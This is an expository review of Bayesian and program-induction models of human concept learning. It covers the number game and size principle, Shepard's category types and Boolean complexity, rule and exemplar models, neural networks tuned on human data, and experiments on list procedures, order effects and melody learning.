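The best-known Bayesian experiment asks people to guess which numbers from 1 to 100 a hidden computer program accepts. They see only a few numbers, picked at random from those it accepts. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum gave eight people such examples and asked them to rate how likely the program was to accept each of 30 other numbers.

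When people saw only the example 60, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings. They gave slightly higher ratings to numbers that were close to 60 or arithmetically related to it. For example, they rated 50 higher than 51, and 63 higher than 43. When the examples were 60, 80, 10 and 30, they rated multiples of ten near 1 and all other numbers near 0. When the examples were 60, 52, 57 and 55, the ratings fell gradually on either side of the examples, dropping below one half about two or three numbers above 60 and below 52.

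The all-or-none answers to 60, 80, 10 and 30 need explaining, because "even numbers" and "multiples of five" also fit those examples. Tenenbaum explains the answers by how likely the examples are under each hypothesis. There are 10 multiples of ten up to 100 and 50 even numbers, so a random example will be 60 with probability 1/10 if the program accepts multiples of ten, and 1/50 if it accepts even numbers. The first example is therefore five times as likely under "multiples of ten" as under "even numbers". Each further example multiplies this likelihood ratio by 5, so after four examples it is 5⁴ = 625.

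For a hypothesis h that contains |h| numbers, the likelihood of a set X of n examples is

P(X | h) = 1 / |h|ⁿ if h contains all the examples, and 0 otherwise

Tenenbaum calls the consequence the size principle. Among hypotheses that fit the examples, smaller ones have a higher likelihood, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. If only three hypotheses were possible and all had the same prior, the posteriors would be:

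| Hypothesis | Numbers it contains | Posterior after 60 | Posterior after 60, 80, 10, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of ten | 10 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| Multiples of five | 20 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Even numbers | 50 | 0.12 | 0.0015 |

The model then predicts by averaging over the hypotheses. Only "multiples of five" contains 35, so the probability that the program accepts 35 falls from 0.29 to 0.06. All three hypotheses contain 20, so the probability that the program accepts 20 stays at 1.

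Tenenbaum's full model has 5,083 hypotheses. All but 33 are runs of consecutive numbers, such as 16 to 23, and the rest are arithmetical sets such as squares, primes and multiples of small numbers. The arithmetical sets share half of the prior equally, and the runs share the other half, with runs of medium length getting the most. The model also explains the gradual ratings. The run from 16 to 23 contains 8 numbers and the run from 15 to 24 contains 10, so for the examples 16, 23, 19 and 20 the likelihood ratio between them is only (10/8)⁴, or about 2.4. Many similar runs therefore keep an appreciable posterior, and averaging over them gives a probability of belonging to the category that declines with a number's distance from the examples.

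Tenenbaum tested whether the model needed both the size principle and averaging over hypotheses by removing them one at a time. A model without the size principle, which only counts how many hypotheses fit, did well after one example but did not become more certain after four. A model that kept the size principle but always used the smallest hypothesis that fits did well for 60, 80, 10 and 30 but generalized too narrowly elsewhere. The full model accounted for 91 percent of the variance in the average ratings, against 74 percent without the size principle and 47 percent without averaging. It accounted for 98 percent in an experiment where people learned new words from photographs. Someone who sees one Dalmatian called a "blicket" is unsure how far the word extends, but after seeing three Dalmatians called blickets, they apply it only to Dalmatians.

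The size principle holds only if the examples come from the category itself, an assumption that *Unifying Principles of Generalization* (Wu, Meder and Schulz, 2024) calls strong sampling. If someone chose numbers without regard to the program and then reported which ones it accepted, every hypothesis that fit the results would have the same likelihood, so four multiples of ten would be no evidence against "even numbers".

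The choice of hypotheses matters just as much. The set that contains only 10, 30, 60 and 80 has a likelihood of 1/4⁴, 39 times that of "multiples of ten". The model gives that set no probability because Tenenbaum left it out, along with nearly all of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of numbers. He had a good reason for his selection, since people's judgements of how similar the digits 0 to 9 are had revealed the same two kinds of set, arithmetical sets and runs of consecutive numbers. But his participants already knew what a multiple of ten was, so the experiment is good evidence about how people weigh hypotheses they already have and provides little evidence about where new ones come from.

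### Six types of category and the length of a rule

When every category is the same size, the size principle does not distinguish between them, so any preference must come from the prior. In 1961 Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins published an experiment of this kind. Their objects had three features with two values each, such as small or large, red or blue, and striped or plain. Participants sorted the eight objects into two groups of four, one object at a time, and learned after each answer whether they were right.

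There are 70 ways to choose four objects out of eight, but many differ only in which feature has which role in the rule. "Small" and "red", for example, are equally simple rules. Grouping such choices together leaves six types. In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, Feldman gave each type a description length, called its Boolean complexity, which is the number of feature words in the shortest rule that uses only "and", "or" and "not". "Small and red, or small and blue" has four feature words, but it means the same as "small", so its complexity is 1.

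| Type | An example of a rule | Feldman's length |
|---|---|---|
| I | small | 1 |
| II | small and red, or large and blue | 4 |
| III | small but not both blue and plain, or large, red and plain | 6 |
| IV | small but not both blue and plain, or large, red and striped | 6 |
| V | small but not both blue and plain, or large, blue and plain | 6 |
| VI | large and either red and plain or blue and striped, or small and either red and striped or blue and plain | 10 |

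In the original experiment, type I was the easiest to learn, followed by type II, then types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard, and finally type VI. Feldman pointed out that his lengths put the types in exactly this order.

The match is slightly less exact than it looks. No fast general method for finding the shortest rule is known, so Feldman used shortcuts, which missed some shorter rules. "Small and striped, or red and plain" picks out the same four objects as the type III rule in the table but uses only four feature words, so type III's shortest rule is no longer than type II's. Type IV also has a shorter rule than the one in the table, with five feature words. The length of the shortest rule therefore doesn't explain why type II would be easier than type III. This matters less if the two types are about equally hard, as Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) conclude in their summary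 of the findings in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*. Either way, description length correctly identifies the easiest and hardest types.

Many theories could correctly order just six types, so Feldman tested 41, with three or four features and two to four members. Participants saw drawings of amoebas that differed in the shape, size, shading and number of their nuclei. They viewed all the members and non-members of a "species" together on a screen for 10 to 20 seconds, then classified each amoeba from memory. Accuracy fell as Boolean complexity rose. Participants were also more accurate when the smaller group was labeled "examples" than when the larger group was, although swapping the labels doesn't change the length of the rule.

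Complexity and labelling together explained about half of the variance in performance. Feldman concludes that complexity predicts difficulty well, but he accepts that unknown strategies influence the results, especially with four features. He also uses the labelling effect to explain why people learn "red and square" more easily than "red or square", though both rules have two feature words. Psychologists had long known about this difference, and many took it as evidence that logical complexity was irrelevant. Feldman attributes it to the general advantage of the smaller group, since with four combinations of colour and shape, "red and square" has one member and "red or square" has three.

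In *The logic of human learning*, Chater (2000) called this an important result in a restricted domain and asked how far it would extend. Fass and Feldman (2002) extended it in *Categorization Under Complexity*, where they found that description length also accounted well for how people learned regular and irregular categories that varied along two dimensions.

### Rules as a Bayesian hypothesis space

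Description length predicts which categories are hard to learn, but not what a learner will believe after seeing only some of the examples. Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) based a prior on description length in *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*. Their model, Rational Rules, has a grammar that builds logical rules through a series of random choices. A longer rule requires more choices, so any particular long rule has a lower prior probability.

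For example, in a simplified grammar, a rule begins with one of six feature words, chosen at random. After each word, the rule either ends, with probability 1/2, or continues with "and" or "or", with probability 1/4 each, and another random word. The rule "small" has probability 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12, and "small or red" has probability 1/6 × 1/4 × 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/288. The shorter rule is therefore 24 times as probable before the learner sees any examples.

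The likelihood in Rational Rules allows for exceptions. In one of the settings that Lake and colleagues use, a label that contradicts the rule has a probability of 0.06 instead of zero. Suppose a learner discovers that a large red object belongs to the category. This observation favours "small or red" by 0.94 to 0.06, or about 16 to 1, which isn't enough to overcome the odds of 24 to 1 against that rule. After a second large red member, the odds are about 10 to 1 in favour of "small or red". The learner therefore treats the first exception as probable noise and changes the rule after the second. Goodman and colleagues report that the model agrees well with several well-known experiments, for individual participants as well as for averages, which makes it less likely that the fit is a product of averaging.

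All these lengths depend on the language in which the rules are written, just as Kolmogorov complexity depends on the universal machine. The type VI category in the table contains exactly the objects with an odd number of the features small, red and striped. Its rule would be short in a language with a single word for "an odd number of". In *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016) use this dependence to study which basic operations people's mental language contains. Their example is "red or square, but not both", which is a long rule in "and", "or" and "not" but a short one if "either but not both" is a basic operation. If people find it harder than "red or square", that is evidence that their mental language lacks this operation. A proposed mental language can therefore be tested by checking whether it predicts people's learning on examples that were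 not used to choose it.

Their experiment was much larger than earlier ones. As Lake and colleagues describe it, participants saw sets of one to five shapes, judged which shapes were "wudsy", and then learned the right answers. Each participant saw 25 sets, and the earlier sets stayed on the screen. Of the 108 concepts, 34, such as "blue or a circle", depended only on an object's own features. The others, such as "the largest blue object in the set", depended on the rest of the set. Participants were right 78 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for always answering "no".

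Piantadosi and colleagues fitted a model of a Bayesian learner with imperfect memory to how people learned, using different sets of basic operations. A rich set of logical operations described people better than a minimal one, even though a single operation, "not both", is enough to build all the others. People also seemed able to use quantification over objects ("every other object is smaller") but not over features ("there is some feature that all of them share"). Kemp's *Quantification and the language of thought* had already proposed, based on an experiment modelled on Shepard's, that people quantify over objects more readily than over features.

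This is some of the best evidence that people learn categories as if by searching for rules in a language. But according to Lake and colleagues, the best-fitting model treated about half of the object labels as random noise, which leaves much of what people did unexplained by rules. Piantadosi and colleagues also warn that most human concepts may not take the form of logical rules.

### Prototypes and exemplars

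Everyday categories are the main reason to doubt that people represent categories as rules. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed that people agree about which members of a category are the best examples of it. They consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, and they are quicker to confirm that a robin is a bird. A rule such as "has feathers and lays eggs" applies equally to both, so it doesn't explain these differences. It can also be hard to find a rule that fits. Wu and colleagues give the example of a sandwich, where the rule "food between two pieces of bread" excludes open sandwiches.

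In prototype models, a learner stores a summary of the category, such as the average of its members, and accepts new objects that are close enough to it. In exemplar models, the learner stores the individual examples and compares a new object with all of them. Both directly explain why people judge a robin to be a more typical bird than a penguin, since a robin is closer to the average bird and resembles more individual birds.

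An exemplar model usually gives the probability that an object x belongs to category A as

P(A | x) = similarity of x to the stored members / similarity of x to all stored objects

For example, suppose similarity is 1 for identical objects and each differing feature multiplies it by 0.2. Take the type IV category, which contains the small red striped object and the three objects that differ from it in one feature. For the small red striped object, similarity to the members is 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6, and similarity to the non-members is 3 × 0.04 + 0.008 = 0.128. The model therefore puts it in the category with probability 1.6/1.728, or 0.93. The same calculation gives 0.74 for each of the other three members. The small red striped object is thus the most typical member, although nothing in the model represents a prototype.

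Shepard's types are a serious problem for simple prototype models, because people learn type II without great difficulty and a learner who stored only averages could not learn it at all. In type II, half the members are small, half are red and half are striped, and the same is true of the non-members, so the two groups have identical averages.

Exemplar models can handle type II, and can reproduce the order of difficulty if the learner also adjusts attention. Suppose that attention is limited and that the learner moves it to the features that matter. If only size matters, a difference in size now multiplies similarity by 0.008. If two features matter, a difference in either multiplies it by 0.09. The average probability of a correct answer is then:

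| Type | Attention spread evenly | Attention on the features that matter |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| II | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| IV | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| VI | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Moving attention doesn't help with types IV and VI, because all three features matter. The right-hand column has the same order as Shepard's results, even though the calculation uses no rules. John Kruschke's exemplar model ALCOVE learns where to direct attention in much this way.

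The left-hand column also implies that type II should be harder than type IV if people can't attend to the features separately. People do find type II harder than types III, IV and V when the features blend together in perception, as the brightness and saturation of a colour do. The rules are the same length as before, so description length alone doesn't explain the change. This is stronger evidence for exemplar models than typicality is.

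Typicality is weak evidence against rules. In 1983 Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found that people rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, even though they know that "odd" has an exact definition. People can evidently have both a rule and a sense of typicality for the same category. Graded answers can also come from a Bayesian learner who is unsure which of several rules is right, as in the number game.

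Wu and colleagues think the dispute has largely ended in favour of hybrid models, and they count Tenenbaum's model as one. Lucas (2022), in *Computational Cognitive Science Lecture 9*, objects to calling it a hybrid because it uses one mechanism, which behaves like a rule or a similarity judgement depending on the examples. Lucas is right about the mathematics, but the colour results suggest that people's answers depend on how they perceive and attend to objects, and a list of hypotheses with priors doesn't by itself include perception or attention.

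### A Bayesian model tuned on human answers

Lake and colleagues used a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers, to find out what a Bayesian model misses. They first trained the network to imitate the Bayesian model. To do this, they drew hypotheses at random from the model's prior, used each to generate examples, and trained the network to predict the next answer. For the number game, they generated 100,000 of these practice tasks, and the trained network's predictions correlated 0.997 with the Bayesian model's. They then trained the network further on people's answers and kept the version that best predicted a separate set of human answers.

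They repeated this for the number game, the 108 logical concepts, Shepard's types I to IV, and a task in which people learned an invented language. In that language, "dax" might mean a red circle and "zup" a yellow one, and "dax blicket zup" would mean red, yellow, red. Participants had to work out such rules from 14 examples and apply them to new combinations. Lake and colleagues compared the Bayesian model with three networks: one trained only to imitate it, one trained only on human answers, and one trained on both. The log-likelihoods below are for human answers that were not used to train the models.

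| Model | Number game | Logical concepts | Shepard's types | Invented language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model | −31,332.6 | −79,023.3 | −5,554.4 | not calculated |
| Imitation only | −31,435.7 | −77,249.9 | −5,601.1 | −466.4 |
| Human answers only | −31,465.2 | −106,926.3 | −5,924.7 | −1,653.6 |
| Imitation, then human answers | −28,157.9 | −69,423.8 | −5,260.8 | −343.6 |

The network with both kinds of training did best on every task. Scores in different columns are not comparable because the number of answers differs. In the number game, the Bayesian model's predictions had a correlation of 0.66 with the proportion of people who accepted each number, and the tuned network's predictions had a correlation of 0.81.

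A correlation of 0.66 means that the model explains 44 percent of the variance, far below the 91 percent that Tenenbaum reported for nearly the same model. Tenenbaum's participants gave ratings instead of yes-or-no answers, and he adjusted two of the model's parameters, but the choice of examples probably matters most. Tenenbaum used a few sets that clearly suggested one rule or clearly suggested none, while the newer data cover 255 sets, many of them more ambiguous.

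The pair 66 and 78 is one of the untidy sets. There are 16 multiples of 6 up to 100 and 50 even numbers, so the size principle favours "multiples of 6" by (50/16)², or about 10 to 1. The Bayesian model gives "multiples of 6" a posterior of 0.53 and "even numbers" 0.05. People mostly answered as if the rule were "even numbers", and the tuned network's answers were consistent with a weight of 0.46 on that hypothesis. The network's answers were also partly consistent with "numbers ending in 6", which has a likelihood of zero in the Bayesian model because 78 doesn't end in 6.

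People were similarly reluctant to settle on one rule for 8, 80 and 48. The Bayesian model gives "multiples of 8" a posterior probability of 0.89, but people also accepted many other even numbers and numbers ending in 8. They also accepted the numbers in the eighties, which even the tuned network failed to predict.

These answers could mean that people use Bayes' rule with a different prior. Lake and colleagues tested this by fitting a separate prior probability for each of the 5,084 hypotheses in their version of the model. The score on unseen sets did not improve (−31,419.3). They also let each hypothesis assign its own probability to every number, so a number could belong to a category to some degree. This raised the score to −28,736.7, about four-fifths of the way from the original model to the tuned network. The Bayesian model's main weakness therefore seems to be its sharp categories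 and exact likelihoods, more than its prior. The revised model still multiplies and averages as Bayes' rule requires, but with more than half a million adjustable parameters, it is no longer a simple theory of what people believe.

In the other tasks, people also preferred simpler rules than the Bayesian models predicted. When the rule was "the largest blue object in the set", some people accepted blue objects that were not the largest. On Shepard's types, both younger and older adults gave more weight to single-feature rules than Rational Rules does. In the invented language, about a quarter of errors came from translating each word into exactly one circle. People therefore do prefer short descriptions when they learn, and these particular priors underestimate that preference.

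The comparison on Shepard's types is less fair than the others, because the tuned network also received each participant's age group and stage of practice, and Rational Rules did not. However, a network tuned on one laboratory's data predicted people in another experiment, published six years later, nearly as well as one tuned on that experiment itself (−5,331.1 against −5,298.7). The tuning must have captured something more general than the habits of one group of participants.

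The network trained only on human answers had the lowest score on all four tasks because it had too little to learn from. It had about 30 million adjustable numbers, and the human data consisted of 178 sets of examples in the number game and 166 people in the invented language. From these it had to learn both the task, such as which numbers are multiples of ten, and the ways in which people depart from the ideal answer. The other networks had already learned the task from between 100,000 and a million practice problems. Lake and colleagues note that networks can learn directly from human answers when there are very many of them, so the low scores are not evidence that people start out as Bayesians. They also say that their two stages of training are not a theory of how children develop. By one measure, this network beat the Bayesian model in the number game. Its predictions were off by 0.22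 on a typical number, compared with 0.30 for the Bayesian model, although it was worse at predicting which numbers people would accept more often.

Models that search for programs have had similar results with pictures. In *Compositional diversity in visual concept learning*, Zhou, Feinman and Lake (2024) showed people a few "alien figures" made of simple shapes and asked them to recognise or make others of the same kind. A Bayesian model that searched for short drawing programs predicted well which figures people would accept. But when people made new figures, they often chose one that completed a pattern in the examples, such as the missing orientation in a series. The model had no way to do this, and Zhou and colleagues needed neural components to capture such habits.

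### What final answers leave open

Lake and colleagues' imitation network gives almost the same answers as a model that weighs 5,084 hypotheses, yet it has no list of hypotheses and doesn't apply Bayes' rule. It turns the examples into an answer in a single pass. So if a person's answers matched the Bayesian model just as closely, we would still know little about how she reached them. She might be weighing hypotheses, or she might have learned from long experience to respond as this network does. Tenenbaum offers his model as a computational-level account, and suggests that the brain may approximate it with separate processes for rules and for similarity.

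Final answers are equally ambiguous when they differ from the model's. Someone who answers "even" to 66 and 78 may have considered "multiples of 6" and found it less convincing, or may never have thought of it. In the first case, her prior or her likelihoods differ from the model's. In the second, her search differs, and she might agree at once if somebody suggested the rule. Lake and colleagues can't separate these possibilities because they describe the tuned network using the original model's hypotheses. They acknowledge that the network may rely on other hypotheses that this method would miss.

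The proportion of people who accept a number may also hide disagreements between individuals. Asking each person again would help to detect these, but asking for a guess after every example would help more, because it would show which rules each person tried and gave up. It would also show whether, unlike in Tenenbaum's model, the order of the examples affected the answers.

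## Experiments that follow learning step by step

One of the best-known studies of program induction measured only final answers. In 2015 Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum modelled how people learn handwritten characters, using Omniglot, a set of 1,623 characters from 50 writing systems with both images and records of the pen strokes. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (Parab, 2026) describes their model as representing each character as a small program that builds it from parts, sub-parts and spatial relations. The program includes chance variation, so each run produces a slightly different example, as in a person's handwriting. After a single example of a new character, the model recognised other examples of it as accurately as people did, and more accurately than common deep-learning models of the time. This was good evidence that program induction can work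 with very little data, but it didn't show how people search for the right program.

### Procedures for changing a list

In *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans*, Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues (2024) recorded learning in more detail. They wrote 250 procedures that turn one list of numbers into another, and gave each participant ten of them, chosen at random, with 11 trials for each. On every trial, the participant saw an input list, typed the whole output list they expected, and then saw the correct one. All earlier lists and guesses stayed on the screen, so participants didn't have to remember them.

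One procedure writes every number twice, so that [9, 2] becomes [9, 9, 2, 2]. Nearly everyone learned it within three examples. Another writes the third, second and first numbers, then a 4, then the fifth and seventh numbers, so that [1, 7, 8, 2, 5, 6, 1] becomes [8, 7, 1, 4, 5, 1]. About half the participants never worked this out, and the others usually needed three to five examples.

Rule and colleagues analysed the first 100 procedures, using data from 389 people. Participants gave the correct list 52 percent of the time on average, ranging from 4 to 87 percent depending on the procedure. A random guess would almost never be correct. Participants with substantial programming experience did only slightly better than those with none, averaging 53 percent compared with 49 percent. The researchers had excluded 106 of the 498 participants, some for having fewer than ten correct answers, which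 could have inflated these figures. But when they repeated the experiment with participants from another website, they excluded only one person and average accuracy was higher.

### How much searching people could do

Searching for such procedures is hard because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. With 20 basic operations, there are 3.2 million sequences of five operations and about 10 trillion sequences of ten.

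Rule and colleagues propose that people shorten the search with operations that revise whole programs. Their model begins the doubling task by memorising an example as a rule, "for [1, 3, 9, 7], answer [1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7]". A second operation breaks this rule into smaller ones, such as "write 1 twice, then deal with [3, 9, 7]" and "write 3 twice, then deal with [9, 7]". A third compares the smaller rules, keeps what they share and puts a variable wherever they differ. The result is "write the first number twice, then deal with the rest", which works for any list. The model thus finds the program in three operations, whereas a search that altered one small piece at a time would have to find it largely by chance.

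The model's prior depends on both the program and the series of operations that produced it:

prior ∝ √[P(operations) × P(program)]

Both factors favour short expressions. When Rule and colleagues removed either one, the model learned much less well, so its fit to people depends on how hard a program is to find as well as on the program's length.

With 500,000 search steps per trial, the model learned about as fast as people did. So did an older Bayesian model called Fleet, which makes random local changes and has no operations for revising whole programs. A third model listed programs roughly from shortest to longest and stopped at the first one that fitted, much like Levin's search. Even with more than a million steps per trial, it did no better than people at the 25th percentile. People may well prefer short programs, but with these basic operations, searching in order of length poorly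 describes how they find them.

Half a million steps is also far more than people have time for. The median response took 14.7 seconds, and three-quarters of responses took less than 29.5 seconds. If each step took 5 to 10 milliseconds, a person could take about 3,000 to 6,000 steps in 29.5 seconds. At half a second to a second per step, which is more realistic for a conscious thought, they could take only 30 to 60. Even these numbers may be too high, since participants spent part of the time reading and typing.

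The model can learn with far fewer than half a million steps, which favors the theory. With 5,000 steps per trial, it still learned procedures at 84 percent or more of its earlier rate, while Fleet's rate fell sharply. With 500, 50 or even 20 steps, it learned more slowly but stayed within the range of human performance.

The model's efficiency depends on eight operations that Rule and colleagues chose, and most of the 100 procedures require the kinds of reasoning that these operations perform. The model never gave a correct answer on 12 procedures, all of which involved repeating a step along the list. They included finding the largest number, adding up the numbers and reversing the list, and people got these three right well over half the time. The experiment therefore supports the general idea that people have efficient ways of revising a hypothesis, but these eight operations are at best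 a small part of what people use.

### Five proposals from a language model

In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026) replaced the hand-picked operations with GPT-4, a large language model (a neural network trained on a vast amount of human text). In their model, each hypothesis is a rule described in English and also written in the programming language Python. Shorter English descriptions have higher priors. To get the likelihood, the model runs the Python version on the examples and checks whether it gives the right outputs, allowing for a small chance of error.

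The model keeps only a few hypotheses, called particles, at a time. After each new example, GPT-4 receives all the examples so far and the current particles, and proposes new or revised hypotheses. The model weights each hypothesis by its prior times its likelihood. It then draws a new set of particles at random according to these weights, so probable hypotheses may appear several times and improbable ones tend to disappear. For instance, if three hypotheses have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, ten new particles will include, on average, six copies of the first, three of the second and one of the third. *Perceptual estimation obeys Occam's razor* lists reasons psychologists like such methods: they take one observation at a time, their answers vary by chance as people's do, and the number of particles can represent a limit on mental resources.

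With only five proposals per example, this model fitted people's average accuracy on the 250 procedures far better than Rule and colleagues' model did with 500,000 steps. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because Rule and colleagues had set aside 150 of the procedures as unsuited to their model's small programming language. Piriyakulkij and colleagues also compared learning curves, which show how accuracy changes from one trial to the next, for 100 procedures. Their model came closest to the human curve for 70 of them. For about half of the other 30, Rule and colleagues' model came closest, and for the rest it was a version of the new model that considers all the examples at once instead of one by one. The comparison of learning curves is better evidence than the comparison of average accuracy, though Piriyakulkij and colleagues acknowledge that their model misses some details of the curves.

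The figures of five and 500,000 also count different things. Each step in the older model makes and checks one change to a small program. To write one proposal, GPT-4 runs an enormous network about once per word, and it can write good proposals only because of the computation that went into its training. The result suggests that people who already have good ideas about what to try need to try very few of them, but it doesn't imply that acquiring those ideas takes little computation.

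### The same numbers in a different order

Order effects are a more direct test of whether people update their beliefs exactly. Pratiksha Thaker, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman studied them in *Online learning of symbolic concepts* (2017), using a version of the number game in which the examples arrive one at a time. Piriyakulkij and colleagues describe two of the sequences:

- 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36, 39
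- 30, 33, 24, 21, 36, 31, 39

Two sequences contain the same seven numbers and differ only in the position of 31. People who see 31 second conclude that the category is something like "numbers around 30", while people who see it sixth conclude that the category is "multiples of three" and disregard the 31.

An exact Bayesian learner who regards the examples as independent would ignore their order, because the posterior depends on the product of the likelihoods and a product is the same in any order. For example, suppose there are only two hypotheses, "20 to 40", which contains 21 numbers, and "multiples of three", which contains 33. Suppose also that "multiples of three" starts out 100 times as probable, and that one example in a hundred is an error, equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100. Each multiple of three in the sequence then favours "20 to 40" by about 1.57 to 1, because that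 set is smaller, and 31 favours it by about 472 to 1. The probability of "multiples of three" changes as follows:

| Examples seen | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 comes second | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 31 comes sixth | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The two learners disagree strongly in the middle of the sequence but agree by the sixth example, whereas the two groups of people still disagree. A modeller could choose a prior that explains either group's final answer, but no single prior explains both.

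A learner with few particles can reach the same conclusions as people. After five multiples of three, "20 to 40" has a probability of 0.09. If the learner draws 70 particles independently according to the hypotheses' probabilities, the chance that none of them is "20 to 40" is about 0.002. The chance is 0.16 with 20 particles and 0.76 with three. A learner who has lost that hypothesis when 31 arrives has to treat 31 as an error, unless she thinks of "20 to 40" again. When 31 comes second, it immediately makes "multiples of three" improbable. The later numbers also lie between 20 and 40, so they give her no reason to return to "multiples of three".

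Thaker and her colleagues also had some participants memorise three other numbers while they played. This made them hold on more firmly to their early hypothesis. Piriyakulkij and colleagues reproduced the change by cutting the number of particles in their model from 70 to 20. They report that their model fitted people better than Thaker's, which used 130 particles normally and 70 to represent distraction.

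The order of examples could affect even an exact Bayesian if she did not think the examples were independent. She might suspect, for instance, that somebody had put the most typical ones first. But it's hard to see why memorising three numbers would strengthen that suspicion, whereas it could easily leave less room in memory for alternative hypotheses.

In other tasks, the latest observation has too much influence instead of too little. *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* considers people who watch a series of events of two kinds and predict the next. Their predictions lean towards whatever has just happened. The proposed explanation is that holding precise beliefs is costly, so after each event a person replaces the exact posterior with an approximation that minimises

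distance from the exact posterior + λ × cost of holding the belief

where λ is the importance of the cost. If λ is zero, the person updates exactly. This is an application of resource rationality, as the particle account can be, but the two accounts place the limit on different things. An order effect is therefore evidence against exact updating with independent examples, and its direction helps to show which approximation people use.

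### When more computation makes a worse model of people

People often choose the evidence they learn from. In the game Zendo, a player tries to discover a hidden rule by building arrangements of coloured shapes and finding out whether each one follows it. Piriyakulkij and colleagues used data from an experiment in which people built seven arrangements and then judged eight new ones.

The model uses GPT-4 to generate possible arrangements, then builds the one with the highest expected information gain. If the particles are evenly divided on whether an arrangement follows the rule, the answer provides one bit of information. If they are divided 90 to 10, the answer provides 0.47 bits on average, because it is easier to predict.

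As Piriyakulkij and colleagues gave the model more computation, it matched people's judgements better at first and then worse. They take this as evidence that people's computation is limited. The result is evidence that people fall short of a more powerful learner, but there could be other reasons for this. A player who considered many hypotheses but forgot some results, or stopped paying attention, would also do worse than the ideal. The experiment with distracted players of the number game is more informative here because it changed the demands on people, not just the model's settings.

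At its best, the model fitted the Zendo data better than a Bayesian model designed for them. It also reproduced people's tendency to judge arrangements that break the rule more accurately than those that follow it, which GPT-4 alone did not. Part of this success may come from the model's assumptions about noise, which on average give a probability of 0.7 to a "yes" for an arrangement that follows the rule and 0.9 to a "no" for one that breaks it. The prior also differs between tasks. A five-word description is twice as probable as a ten-word one in the list task, four times as probable in Zendo and about 148 times as probable in the number game. Piriyakulkij and colleagues tailored their model much less than earlier modellers did, but they didn't use one fixed model for every task.

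### Melodies and a growing library

In these models, a learner starts each task with the same resources for describing it, but people presumably carry something over from earlier tasks. *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* (Zhao, Lucas and Bramley, 2024) represents this with a library. When the model finds a concept that explains the data well, it stores the concept and its parts, and can then use them as if they were basic operations. This can explain an order effect in causal learning. People could acquire a complex concept if the examples let them form a key part of it first, but they often failed when the same examples came in reverse order.

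Zhou, Nagy and colleagues (2026), in *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning*, applied the idea to music. (This is a different group from the one that studied alien figures.) Their model describes a melody with operations such as "go up", "repeat" and "reverse". Suppose it has heard D E F B. It might store "go up three steps from D", which gives D E F G and gets the last note wrong. If three more Bs follow, it can go back and revise this to "go up two steps from D, then play B four times", which gives all seven notes correctly. Its aim is to minimise

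number of wrong notes + β × description length

where β is the importance of brevity. Two further settings limit how many candidate programs the model considers and how far back it can revise.

The model has a local library for the current melody and a global library for all melodies so far. When it needs a new piece of program, the probability of each candidate is proportional to

n(local) + α(local) × n(global) + α(local) × α(global) × H

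Here n(local) and n(global) are the numbers of recorded uses of the candidate in each library, H is its probability under the basic grammar, and the two α settings control how much weight the model gives to sources beyond each library. Suppose both α settings are 1 and H is 0.001. A candidate with two uses in the local library and six in the global one scores 8.001, while an equally complex candidate with no previous uses scores 0.001. The familiar one is about 8,000 times as probable, which makes its description about 13 bits shorter, so what a learner finds simple depends on what she has heard before.

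Zhou and colleagues tested the model on 96 people. Each learned five melodies in segments of about 15 notes, pressing the key for each note as it appeared and then playing the segment from memory. After five segments of a melody, they made up a continuation. Participants got 46 percent of the notes wrong when playing from memory, compared with 64 percent for a model that used only the previous note and 83 percent for random playing.

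Participants' mistakes tended to make the melody simpler. Zhou and colleagues classified a mistake as a simplification if the notes played had a shorter description in terms of the basic operations than the correct notes did. Simplifications were more than five times as common as the next largest group, repetitions of earlier material. The comparison is somewhat biased towards simplification, because there are many ways to simplify a melody but few ways to make other changes, such as shifting a whole phrase up by the same interval. However, the classification didn't use any model's library, so it didn't depend on the theory's main assumption.

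Reaction times provide separate evidence. People played in groups of about five notes, with longer pauses between groups. The pauses tended to come where the two-library model starts a new piece of program, and this model predicted them better than any rival. But two rivals placed many boundaries in the same positions, so the timing is clearer evidence for program-like pieces than for two libraries.

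Zhou and colleagues then fitted five models to each person's notes:

| Model | What it can reuse | People it fitted best |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Runs of a single note | 3 |
| Chunking | Exact strings of notes | 2 |
| Fixed grammar | Nothing from earlier melodies | 17 |
| One library | Programs, in one shared store | 21 |
| Two libraries | Programs, in a local and a global store | 53 |

For 91 of the 96 people, the best model combines operations into programs. The evidence for two libraries is weaker, since the two-library model was best for only a bare majority. When Zhou and colleagues tested their method on artificial data, about a quarter of the data sets it attributed to the two-library model came from another model. The two-library model predicted people's continuations best, but its predicted error rates had a correlation of only 0.23 with people's actual error rates, so it explained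 about 5 percent of the differences between individuals.

The word "path-dependent" in the title refers to the model's prediction that the order of the melodies affects what a person learns. Zhou and colleagues did not compare people who heard the same melodies in different orders, so the experiment didn't test this prediction. They suggest this comparison as future work. In *Concept Learning as Program Learning*, Rule, Campero and colleagues (2020) had already derived a similar prediction for lists, that people would learn more from a planned sequence of procedures than from a random one.

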